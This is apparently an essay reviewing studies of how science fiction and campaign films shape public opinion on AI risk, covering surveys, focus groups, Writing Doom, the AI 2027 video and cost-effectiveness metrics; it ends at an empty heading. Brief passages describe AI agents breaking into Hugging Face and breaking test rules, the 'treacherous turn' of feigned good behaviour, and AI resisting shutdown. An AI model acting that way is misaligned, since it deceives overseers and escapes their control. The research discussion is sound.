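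In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that dangers the earlier groups had regarded as conjecture now seemed real.

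The August participants compared the incident with *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Years after watching them, people could still use these stories to make sense of the news, though the stories did not always suit the incident. *2001* fits it fairly well, but *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), in which lorries and lawnmowers come to life and kill people, does not help explain why an AI agent would break the rules of a test.

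This evidence is suggestive but weak. The groups were small, Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or give any scores, and people in a focus group influence one another. The script also changed in several ways at once. Engagious dropped a claim that AI makes people "dumber", added a claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risk sounds like Hollywood. That last change probably prompted some of the film titles.

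Participants in the July groups supported all six policies Engagious described, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a film might frighten people without changing their views on regulation, because they already favour it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. It recommends emphasising concrete harms instead. The paper was written by people from advocacy and campaign organisations, who have practical experience of the problem and a stake in the answer.

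### What a proper trial would measure

The AI studies measured different things, and few of them used fiction:

| Study | Material | Concern | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Short stories, mostly based on news reports | Measured before and after | Not measured |
| Appel and colleagues | Fiction film | Not measured | Self-rated clarity only |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rewritten news headlines | Ratings of capability, likelihood and impact | Not measured |
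| Hou and colleagues | Extracts from published articles | Opinions about AI before and after | Comprehension of the articles only |
| *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* | Short article | Perceived threat and anxiety | Not measured |
| Engagious | Campaign script about a real incident | Dial ratings and discussion | Not measured |

Hou and colleagues came closest to testing understanding, because their reading test had right answers. But people can remember what an article says about AI without being able to explain how a machine with a harmless task might become dangerous.

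*2001* would be a good film for a trial because it leaves HAL's motive unclear. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film, watch the film followed by a two-minute explanation of HAL's conflicting orders, read the same explanation as a short article, or watch an unrelated film. Everyone would then rate their concern and explain in their own words why an AI might resist being turned off. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from could subtract a point for a confident mistake, as in the study of *IMAGINAITION*. If the film alone made people more worried and more likely to answer that the AI hates people, it would have raised their concern but worsened their understanding.

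The trial would need many more people than Appel and colleagues had. Each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level. That is about 280 people per group if the film has the average effect of 0.236, and 1,250 if its effect is 0.112, as is typical of field experiments. With four groups, the totals are about 1,130 and 5,000.

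Viewers who answer questions before the film could learn from them what to look out for, so half of the participants should answer only afterwards. All participants should answer again a month later, since effects tend to fade. In a separate part of the trial, people could choose between the film, the article and something unrelated to AI, which would show whether the film reaches people who would never read the article.

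In a trial of a game, many players will stop before the end. Those who reach the HypnoDrones in *Universal Paperclips* are likely to be more patient, and perhaps more interested in AI, than those who give up after ten minutes. Researchers should therefore analyze the results of everyone they asked to play, however long each person lasted. The measured effect will be smaller, but closer to the game's effect on the people who try it.

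## What long exposure to science fiction does to people's picture of AI

A single film usually shifts opinion a little, but many people have been watching hostile computers and friendly robots since childhood. Researchers can't assign people to watch decades of science fiction, so they ask people what they have watched and compare the answers with their opinions. The results are mixed. In one survey the keenest viewers were more opposed to AI weapons, in another people who had seen more robot films liked robots better, and in a third science fiction viewing had no overall link with support for AI.

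### What the surveys found

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaring the public with an image from films. Young and Carpenter tested whether the label changed people's attitudes, as they explain in Good Authority, a political science site. They also gave respondents a list of popular films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so they had just been reminded of the films, and half answered it afterwards.

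Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just been reminded of it, but this applied only to the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call the effect among these fans strong but give no figure for it in the article. Only a strong effect would show up in such a small group. If the most devoted tenth of the sample was 100 people, half of them reminded, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points between the two halves could easily be chance.

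Few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their fears, and most gave ethical or tactical reasons. In an earlier survey that Carpenter described on the blog Duck of Minerva, support for the campaign was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". She concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label. She seems right about the label, but people's stated reasons are weaker evidence about the influence of films, because people can forget where a fear came from.

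Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, measured support for AI in general. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They combined answers about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether into a score from 0 to 4. Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, on a four-point scale that went up to "nearly every day".

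Viewing by itself barely predicted changes in support. Each step up the viewing scale was associated with a change of 0.02 points between the two surveys, with a standard error of 0.03. After allowing for earlier opinions and backgrounds, the most frequent viewers therefore probably ended up between 0.12 points below and 0.24 points above the least frequent ones. Even the upper figure is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

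Viewing mattered more in combination with other habits. The table gives the support scores that the researchers' statistical model predicted for the autumn:

| Other habit | Seldom watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

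Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news made fans more supportive because it was mostly favourable. Of 114 news stories from the period, 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of hand. They suggest that talking about technology had the opposite effect because menacing machines make better conversation than helpful ones. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations, and the combinations of habits explained less than one percentage point of the variation in opinion. The two effects also partly offset each other. By the model's coefficients, a person who watches science fiction, follows the news and talks about technology nearly every day would score about 0.2 points lower than someone who does only the last two.

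The same survey asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Eleven percent named a fictional machine or film, most often *The Terminator*, and 13% named a danger such as surveillance or job losses. Only 56 people, or 3%, thought first of AI taking over or ending the world. Frequent viewers were more likely to name something fictional, but no more likely to name a danger. Each step up the viewing scale multiplied the odds of naming something fictional by about 1.3. (The article prints the odds ratio as 10.02, which doesn't fit its own coefficient.) People who named a fictional machine supported AI about as much as everyone else, but those who named a danger scored 0.26 points lower.

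Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans the same spring for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), asking where they got their information about AI and how realistic they found the AI in 15 films, series and games. People who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Their odds of believing that it could replace human jobs were 1.39 times as high, but the figure for people who named the news was similar, at 1.45.

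Opinions differed more between people who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. Nader and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios, which can sound larger than they are. They describe the first group as nearly four times as likely to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, for example, but the shares are 42% and 15%. The other percentages below also come from the counts in their article:

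| Belief | Finds entertainment realistic | Finds it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| "I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI" | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The first and last rows leave out people who took neither side. The gap for taking over the world, 24% to 19% between groups of 455 and 175 people, could easily be due to chance. Nader and colleagues report it as significant, perhaps because their test included people with no clear view on realism.

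People who trust what they see on screen are thus more hopeful about AI, perhaps because they have in mind works other than the *Terminator* films, in which the AI Skynet tries to wipe out humanity. More than half of respondents found *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films. The games ranged from 31% for *Halo* to 42% for *Mass Effect*, with *Portal* at 37%. Belief could also come first, since someone who already expects to befriend an AI may find *Her* realistic for that reason. The survey measured how realistic people found these works, not how many hours they had spent on them.

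The most benign picture of science fiction comes from Riek, Adams and Robinson's *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011). They asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their dislike of robots with an 11-item questionnaire. The more films people had seen, the less they disliked robots. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all have likeable robots, each had a small separate link with warmer attitudes. *The Terminator* and *2001* had no significant link with attitudes.

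*Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) reports an online study of 433 people. Those who knew of more fictional robots that they saw negatively were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. People with more experience of robots in the media also had higher expectations of what real robots can do.

### Why the answers differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. Someone could love WALL-E, want more money for AI research and still oppose a drone that picks its own targets. Riek and colleagues would count that person as pro-robot, Brewer and colleagues as pro-AI, and Young and Carpenter as hostile to autonomous weapons.

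Science fiction also portrays AI in very different ways. *Star Wars* has helpful droids, while *The Terminator* has a computer that tries to exterminate humanity. If the two kinds of story push opinion in opposite directions, a survey that counts only hours or titles will show little or no overall effect.

People also choose what they watch, so a survey could find that science fiction fans support AI more than other people do even if science fiction had reduced their support. Imagine 100 people, of whom 30 are technology enthusiasts. Eighteen of the enthusiasts and 14 of the other 70 watch a lot of science fiction. Suppose that 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of the others support AI, and that the films have no effect on anyone. Then about 63% of heavy viewers support AI, compared with 47% of light viewers, because a larger share of heavy viewers are enthusiasts. If the films instead reduced support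 among heavy viewers by 10 percentage points, about 53% of them would support AI, which is still more than among light viewers.

Riek and colleagues note that people who enjoy science fiction are probably interested in technology already. Their sample makes this problem worse, since 132 of the 287 respondents answered the questions at a London event built around *Blade Runner*. Brewer and colleagues guard against it best because they measured how the same people's opinions changed. But enthusiasts may respond differently to six months of news, and 38% of the original sample dropped out. Young and Carpenter could control the wording and order of their questions, which let them test the effect of reminding people of films, but they could not control how much people had watched in the years before.

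None of these surveys can therefore show that long exposure caused an opinion. But they make it unlikely that decades of films about killer robots have frightened the whole public away from AI. If that had happened, heavy viewers should be clearly more hostile than light viewers, unless the films had influenced people who never watch them just as much.

Asking people whether science fiction shaped their view of AI doesn't establish that it did. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) found that 113 of 121 respondents thought science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, including 16 who said it had influenced them extremely. But the researchers recruited respondents on science fiction and AI forums and then among their own contacts, and nobody can observe what those respondents would have thought without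 science fiction. Interviews can, however, record when people bring up fiction and what they use it for.

### Sixty students imagine the future

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025, when many of the students had used it. They excluded science and engineering students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction. Hungarian audiences mostly watch Hollywood science fiction, and no student mentioned a Hungarian work.

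The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected. Surveys often combine these questions, so someone who can describe a robot war in detail may appear to expect one.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being prompted. When describing a bad future, they talked about robot uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, often referring to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would fill in the rest, as when one student answered a question about a bad distant future with just "Like the Matrix!"

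The shorthand works even for people who haven't seen the film. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew about machine takeovers from friends or internet jokes. Seven of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them referred to it anyway. This is a problem for the surveys, in which someone who has never watched *The Terminator* counts as unexposed to it. If nearly everyone has absorbed the plot second-hand, comparing light viewers with heavy viewers will miss whatever effect the two groups share.

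Only two students thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest saw some truth in it, "terribly amplified", as one put it. They expected milder versions of the problems in the films, and several explained that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

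Many students also placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They can't have got that date from *The Terminator*, where humans are already at war with the machines in 2029. Believing that a danger is two centuries away lets people accept it in principle and do nothing about it. That belief may also be a serious mistake if *AI 2027* is even roughly right.

The students' good futures were much less detailed than their bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that wash the dishes and clean the house. The most common theme was an easier life. Only a few mentioned a hopeful portrayal in fiction, and they named *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which simply shows a happy society. Some students described a good future in detail, drawing on their own imagination, games, or the peaceful opening scenes of films in which everything later goes wrong. But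 more than half of the 60 found the bad future easier to talk about. Some of those who found the good one easier may have been describing what they wanted, since one explained that it felt "safer".

Students in the second wave relied less on films. In 2021 and 2022, many students had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri, and some were confident that no machine would match human creativity in the foreseeable future. By 2024, that confidence had largely gone. Students talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair decisions by AI, and drew on their own use of ChatGPT or image generators. Using these tools made the films look exaggerated to some students and less far-fetched to others, who saw that a machine could already talk fluently. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different people each time, so some of the change may come from who took part, but using such a tool every week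 has very likely changed what students think of when they hear "AI".

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" for the difference between the students' vivid bad futures and their vague good ones. In their view, the students wanted a better future but lacked stories to build one from. Science fiction gave them plots, turning points and characters for a disaster, but nothing comparable for a success. This could happen even to someone who finds *The Terminator* completely unbelievable, so a survey that measures only fear or belief would miss it.

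Vicsek and Pinter argue that public debate also narrows when people can't describe a future they want. The public can then only ask what to prevent, and politics becomes a reaction to harms. This gives companies and experts more freedom to decide what AI is for. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They want several competing visions, because a single picture of what is good for humanity may mostly reflect the interests of wealthy countries.

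The interviews show clearly that these students found disaster easier to describe than a good future, although 60 students in one city can't represent the public. They are weaker evidence that science fiction is the reason. Disaster may be easier to describe on any subject, because a bad future needs only one burning city, while a good one involves work, families, money and many things that people disagree about. Researchers could test this by asking similar students to describe the best and worst futures of something that films have mostly ignored, such as public transport. If the bad futures were more vivid by the same margin, films about AI could not be the main cause.

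Vicsek and Pinter did not measure the effect on public debate, such as whether students with vaguer hopes took less part in politics or had fewer ideas about policy. People can also agree on what to prevent without agreeing on what they want instead. In Engagious' focus groups, liberals and conservatives supported the same six safety measures without having to describe an ideal future first. The gap probably matters more when the question is who should benefit from AI. A fear of robot armies doesn't help people decide how to share the income from automated work, and none of the good futures that Vicsek and Pinter quote specifies who would own the robots.

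People can picture a disaster vividly without understanding how it would come about. The student who answered "Like the Matrix!" told the interviewer that machines would be in charge but not how they got there. The bad futures may have been as vague as the good ones on that point, and the film's images may have hidden the lack of an explanation.

Other researchers also think the supply of stories is the problem, but they disagree about what is missing. Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling asked experts about missing AI narratives and whether there is an "AI story crisis". According to Vicsek and Pinter, Chubb and her colleagues mainly want more realistic stories, whereas Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious hopeful ones. The two aims can conflict. A realistic story about a hospital that uses AI to read scans might correct several misconceptions and still leave its audience unable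 to imagine a society much better than their own. A detailed utopia might help them imagine one without correcting the misconceptions.

Paolo Bory, Simone Natale and Christian Katzenbach distinguish "strong" AI narratives, about superintelligence and conflict between humans and machines, from "weak" ones about systems that already exist. They worry that strong narratives draw attention away from present problems. The students mostly used strong narratives for the disasters they imagined and weak ones for their hopes. This fits the worry, but students asked for a *very* negative future will naturally pick something extreme. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which are better evidence on this question, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

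### Audiences who argue with fiction

The British media researcher Jenny Kitzinger has long argued that people are less gullible about fiction than scientists and officials assume. Her evidence comes from technologies other than AI. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) ran 20 focus groups with 133 participants in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology, and participants named more than 40 books, films and programmes. If fiction simply created fear, the technology with the strongest links to science fiction should have worried them most.

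The groups showed the reverse. Fiction was often the first thing people mentioned about nanotechnology, and sometimes the only thing, yet nanotechnology worried them least. GM crops worried them most, but they could hardly think of any fiction about GM crops, even when the researchers asked, and a few people resorted to *Jack and the Beanstalk*. British newspapers showed a similar pattern over six months, referring to fiction in 26% of articles about nanotechnology, 13% of those about human genetics and 9% of those about GM crops.

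Three technologies are too few to prove that fiction is harmless, and they differed in other ways. GM crops had drawn protests and hostile news coverage, and people had to decide whether to eat them. Hughes and Kitzinger think that how the news first presents a technology matters more than the fiction about it. Similarly, Brewer and colleagues found that following technology news predicted a change in support for AI, but watching science fiction did not.

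The participants also drew conclusions that the plots don't obviously invite. *The Boys from Brazil*, in which a Nazi scientist clones Hitler, had reassured two people because they took it to mean that upbringing matters more than genes. Many used *Star Trek* and James Bond films as evidence that fantasies later become useful gadgets. When people thought a frightening story might come true, they supported this with real events, such as the thalidomide scandal, the atomic bomb or the invasion of Iraq. A group of Muslim women connected fictional surveillance technology with the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of September 11, 2001. SCARR, the research network behind the project, describes such references as hooks for social and political concerns, not as direct sources of factual information.

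Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fact with fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and believed, from films, that a human clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. After an explanation, they decided that films had misled them and asked scientists to educate people like them. Fiction seems to influence people's factual beliefs most when they know nothing else about a subject. Much of the public may still be in that position with superintelligence, since most people can now test a chatbot but can't test what a far more capable system would do.

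*Questioning the sci-fi alibi* (Kitzinger, 2010) examines the people who complain about audiences rather than the audiences themselves. Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and found that they often blamed science fiction for public resistance to new technology, with little evidence. She calls this a "sci-fi alibi" because it lets experts treat a concern as irrational without answering it. If a resident objects to police robots and an official blames the films she has watched, they never discuss who controls the robots or what happens when one makes a mistake.

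### "Like *Terminator*"

A film title is a quick way to name a risk. Almost anyone will know that "like *Terminator*" means machines turning on people. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, is quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, as saying he is "continually struck" by how much these films influence debate on the subject. He wonders whether people would fear such weapons without them. Young and Carpenter's survey suggests that most would, but films could still influence the debate by supplying its vocabulary without changing which side people take.

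The same title makes the risk easy to dismiss. One of Hughes and Kitzinger's participants laughed at the term "Frankenstein foods" because it made her picture monster carrots chasing people down the street. That image has nothing to do with whether a modified crop could harm wildlife or make farmers dependent on one supplier. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that people dismiss real concerns about AI in the same way, because the concerns sound like film plots. They infer this from their interviews and did not measure how often it happens.

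Resemblance to a film is poor evidence for or against an AI risk. Screenwriters choose disasters that make good plots, and they have imagined so many that almost any real disaster will resemble some film. It is more useful to ask which part of the film someone means. If someone says the Hugging Face break-in is like *Terminator*, a friend can truthfully reply that the agents didn't hate anyone. That reply rebuts the comparison but doesn't explain the break-in.

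People can also correct a comparison themselves. When someone in one of the GM groups brought up *The Day of the Triffids*, in which walking plants kill people, another participant said they hadn't thought of triffids at all. They were frightened by a crop that drives a multinational's profits because farmers who plant it can use only that company's chemicals. The participant added that some of these companies probably had a larger turnover than most countries, and asked "who's really running the world".

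## Works made to warn or reassure the public

Organisations that fear superintelligence have paid for short films and animations to warn the public, and Google has paid for films that show AI in a less sinister light. The makers usually know roughly how much they spent and how many people watched, but they know much less about what viewers understood or did afterwards.

### *Writing Doom*

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute held a contest for creative work explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. According to the institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), nine judges, including its own communications director, chose from more than 180 entries. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000 but added a sixth of $20,000 for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd.

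The film is set in the writers' room of a television series. The writers have to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of the next season, and a newcomer with a PhD in machine learning complicates their plans. The setting is a clever way to avoid the problems that distort most AI films. The characters spend the film arguing about whether it would make sense to show a superintelligence, give it a face or let anyone defeat it, so Shepherd doesn't have to do any of these things herself.

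In *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024), an interview for the institute's podcast, she explained how she wrote these arguments. The newcomer introduces an idea, and the other writers play with it, extend it and object to it. The head writer is the main sceptic. The three writers come from different generations, and each has an interest that makes part of the argument easier to grasp. One loves music and has already wondered why people value something that does so little for their survival, so he quickly accepts that a machine might value something arbitrary too.

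Whenever Shepherd didn't understand a point, she had a character voice her doubt and then had to find an answer. She had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood it, but when a character suggested simply turning the machine off, she realized she wasn't sure why that wouldn't work.

About a week before filming, a second adviser told Shepherd that she had left out the main reason to worry. This was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. Shepherd added a comparison with a child who inherits a billion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. A dishonest candidate has every reason to be as pleasant in the interview as an honest one, so the child can't tell them apart. She admits that this speech is still "a little bit of a lecture".

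The advisers also objected to the line that ChatGPT "wants to be helpful". Shepherd kept it because the character who says it isn't an expert and would talk that way. The choice was probably reasonable, since Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions.

Shepherd wanted to reach people like her mother, who wouldn't sit down to be informed about AI but might enjoy a story. The film gives its audience more of the risk argument than most feature films do, but viewers hear only laypeople's objections and never see two experts disagree. When an interviewer asked about adding a sceptical machine learning expert, Shepherd saw some comic potential but said there was limited room and that plenty of people were already telling the public not to worry.

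She is uneasy about this kind of persuasion. She believes the film's message, but she knows she could also have made a film to argue that AI risk is unimportant. Making any fiction with a message "just feels like propaganda" to her.

### Millions of views for a forecast

The most popular film of this kind retells *AI 2027*, the date-by-date scenario in which an American company loses control of its AI. It was made by AI in Context, a YouTube channel that the careers charity 80,000 Hours started in 2025. Aric Floyd, a former actor, tells the story to camera using a board game. The makers hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by December 2025 the film had 8.9 million. Their second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million by then.

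| Makers' figures, December 2025 | *AI 2027* film | "MechaHitler" film |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | About $0.11 | About $0.40 |

The makers think the first film did well because it told a story, looked cinematic and had a charming presenter. They also kept testing new titles and thumbnails. A newsletter that went to 500,000 people gave them an advantage most filmmakers lack.

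Some critics thought the story left too little room for the argument. One complained that viewers would not learn how heavily the forecast depends on guesses. The film can't include the written version's optional notes, and each explanation delays the plot. It can therefore introduce the scenario well and still leave viewers unable to judge how likely that scenario is.

Rational Animations, another YouTube channel, makes animated explanations and short fiction. Two of its films adapt stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother away from a burning building, and it can do so by blowing up the building and throwing her clear. In *That Alien Message*, people receive a message from slower-witted beings outside their universe and secretly work out how to take over those beings' world. The film puts humanity in the place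 of the fast-thinking prisoner in Vinge's argument. Viewers naturally side with the people, so they see how reasonable the escape looks to the prisoners.

These films explain single ideas more clearly than a disaster story does, but animation is expensive. Rational Animations reported that it had spent $4,395,132 by September 2025 on all its videos, not only the fiction. By one calculation from that month, it had received about 5 views per dollar, compared with 36 for AI in Context. Its later videos may benefit from earlier spending on staff and training, so these averages don't show what its next film would cost per view.

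### A documentary in cinemas

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* was released in cinemas. In the film, co-director Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, is about to become a father and asks researchers, critics and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether this is a good time to have a child.

*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on March 27, 2026. It took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in two weeks (The Numbers, 2026). At $12 a ticket, that would be about 106,000 people. If they all stayed for the full 104 minutes, they watched about 11 million minutes, compared with 84 million for AI in Context's *AI 2027* film. The comparison leaves out cinemas abroad and home viewing, which began in April. People who buy a ticket probably also watch more closely than people who see nine minutes of a video on a phone.

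Of 57 reviews of *The AI Doc*, 86% were positive, and Rotten Tomatoes summarises them by calling the film a "balanced inquiry". Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, wanted people to discuss its subject more often. But Screen Daily (2026) thought the film lacked "any real perspective or inquisitiveness", and TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) called its balance between the two sides unproductive.

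Even friendly reviewers noticed how little the film teaches about the technology. Nonfics' *The AI Doc* praises the film's personal approach but complains that it spends a long time explaining AI without going deeply into what AI is. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* finds more anxiety than "technological rigor" in the film, but accepts that Roher made it for people who use ChatGPT occasionally and don't know why it is controversial.

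Viewers can understand the risk argument without knowing how a neural network does arithmetic, but they do need to know that an AI's aims come from training. Otherwise it is hard to see why a company would build a machine with the wrong aims. A film that leaves this out can make viewers more worried, but they will have to take the experts' word for why they should be.

A panel at Dartmouth College raised a different objection after a screening in May. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* reports that the panellists agreed the film amplifies hype and anxiety, which benefit AI companies by attracting investment and customers. The philosopher Susan Brison asked why it didn't deal with the growing wealth inequality that the AI race makes worse. Viewers can check that omission themselves, but the claim about companies is harder to assess, because investors who hear that a product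 might end the world could also expect lawsuits and regulation.

### Minutes per dollar

Donors who want to warn the public have to choose between films like these. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a way to compare them, based on the viewer-minute, or one minute of a video watched by one person. They multiply the number of views by the length of the video and the average share watched, then adjust for quality and divide by the cost:

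views × length × share watched × *Q*a × *Q*f × *Q*m ÷ cost

The first weight, *Q*a, rates the audience, with 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher values for people with more influence or useful skills. *Q*f rates fidelity, or how well the video gets an important message across compared with videos by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. *Q*m rates alignment of message, or how far the video agrees with what the donor wants to say, from 1 for the donor's favourite message to −1 for its exact opposite.

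A participant in the discussion that followed estimated that *Writing Doom* achieved about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any quality weights. The 27-minute film had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people watched 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes. The participant divided this by $20,000, assuming the film cost the amount Shepherd won.

Only the views and the length are known. The third is a rule of thumb from conversations with video makers, and the prize is not a budget. Shepherd put her own money into the film before she knew whether she would win anything. A fellow video maker thought she had spent less than $20,000, perhaps less than $10,000, but this leaves out her unpaid time. The result changes a great deal with reasonable alternatives:

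| Average share watched | Cost of $10,000 | Cost of $20,000 | Cost of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 274 | 137 | 46 |
| One third | 456 | 228 | 76 |
| 50% | 684 | 342 | 114 |

Even the lowest of these figures compares well with advertising. Abramovitch estimated that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, excluding production costs, and that paying people the world's average income to watch would buy about 10. But people may take in very different amounts from a video they chose and an advertisement they sat through.

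Creators who checked their own entries found large errors. Abramovitch had estimated that Miles's work cost $1 million, including the value of his time, and produced about 32 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that the total was about 144 million viewer-minutes counting his appearances on another channel, Computerphile. His figures raise the result from about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar to about 480. Part of the difference comes from a disagreement about whether to count unpaid work, which is a real cost even when no donor pays for it.

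The quality weights are even less certain. Abramovitch gave the YouTube channel of Michaël Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers, a combined weight of 0.2. Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7, more than 13 times as high. Abramovitch gave Miles a high audience weight partly because all of the about 50 people he asked had named Miles first. However, he had found most of them at two San Francisco venues popular with people interested in AI. Publishing the weights at least lets donors see the disagreement and substitute their own weights.

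The formula also counts every minute equally. An hour of video watched by 4 million people would score higher than a two-minute introduction watched by 100 million, with 240 million viewer-minutes against 200 million. One critic preferred the short introduction because a good one covers the most important points early. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a very short video, and that he would choose 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes. Neither had data on what viewers would learn in either case.

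### What viewers did next

Trazzi thinks Abramovitch and Chen should count the actions viewers take. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), he describes a video in which a small channel, Siliconversations, asked viewers to email their political representatives and claimed it would take 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations film for the same campaign group, ControlAI, had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

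Trazzi thinks the difference arose because the smaller video repeated a single request. Its viewers may also have been more committed already. An email is better evidence of concern than a view, but a person can send one in 17 seconds without being able to explain why an AI might resist shutdown. Trazzi also warns against counting only immediate actions, because a video with no request can start someone on a career change that takes years.

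In their review of AI in Context's first two films, the makers say they lack good data on who is watching or whether the films change anyone's behaviour. They want viewers to act on what they have learned but aren't sure what viewers should do. The 35,000 comments on the *AI 2027* film and nearly 200,000 new subscribers are signs of interest. When asked what they were trying to achieve, the makers said they had not yet settled on a final measure and didn't know how much impact they were having.

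The makers also thought an hour of video might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At $0.11 per hour watched, the equivalent of one reading hour costs between $0.33 and $33. They consider even the higher figure reasonable compared with their other programmes, but a hundredfold range is too wide to settle whether the next $160,000 should go to a film.

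The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI in newspapers and magazines, reported that an average of 22% of the people it surveyed came to see AI as an existential risk after exposure to its material, and that the change lasted. The group estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. This estimate is much less reliable than the survey result, because it depends on circulation figures that the founder thinks may be too high, and because newspaper readers can skip an article that survey participants were asked to read.

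*Seat at the Table* is a newer short film in which a girl meets her father's AI system and imagines it as a polite, clever child. In her post about it, Shepherd asks readers to show the film to friends and report back. She relies on such reports and says the ones about *Writing Doom* were extremely helpful. They can help a filmmaker find a confusing scene, but they are a poor guide to how the public would react, because the viewers are friends of people who already care about AI risk.

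### Google's less frightening films

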